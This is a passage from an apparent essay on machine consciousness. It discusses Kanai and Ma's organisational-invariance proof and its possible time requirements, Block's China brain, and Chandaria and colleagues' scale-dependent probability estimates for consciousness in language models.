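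Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the same consciousness. They note that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Its main use is to make critics specify what a simulation lacks. They worked out the mathematics only for deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps. Brains are continuous and noisy, and they don't claim that any existing computer realises a brain's organisation.

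The definition could still depend on time in two ways. Kanai and Ma require a simulation to include the body, the environment and the timing of their interaction if these are part of the original organisation. A slowed emulation connected to a real body would then fail, but one in a virtual world might not. They also discuss Block's thought experiment in which the people of China together act as a brain, and suggest that many such strange systems lack the brain's "temporal density". If this means events per simulated second, slowing makes no difference. If it means events per wall-clock second, Kanai and Ma have accepted a physical-time requirement and would need to set a minimum speed.

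Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat the choice of scale as the main source of disagreement about machine consciousness. They arrange theories by the level of description critical to each, and treat dependence on a particular material as a limit on what can realise those levels. For current language models, they calculate probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending partly on how much weight they give each level. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of the assumptions and are not an empirical estimate. The same method would presumably also give a wide range for a spike-perfect emulation, and more precise spikes would narrow it only for people who think that spikes are the right level.
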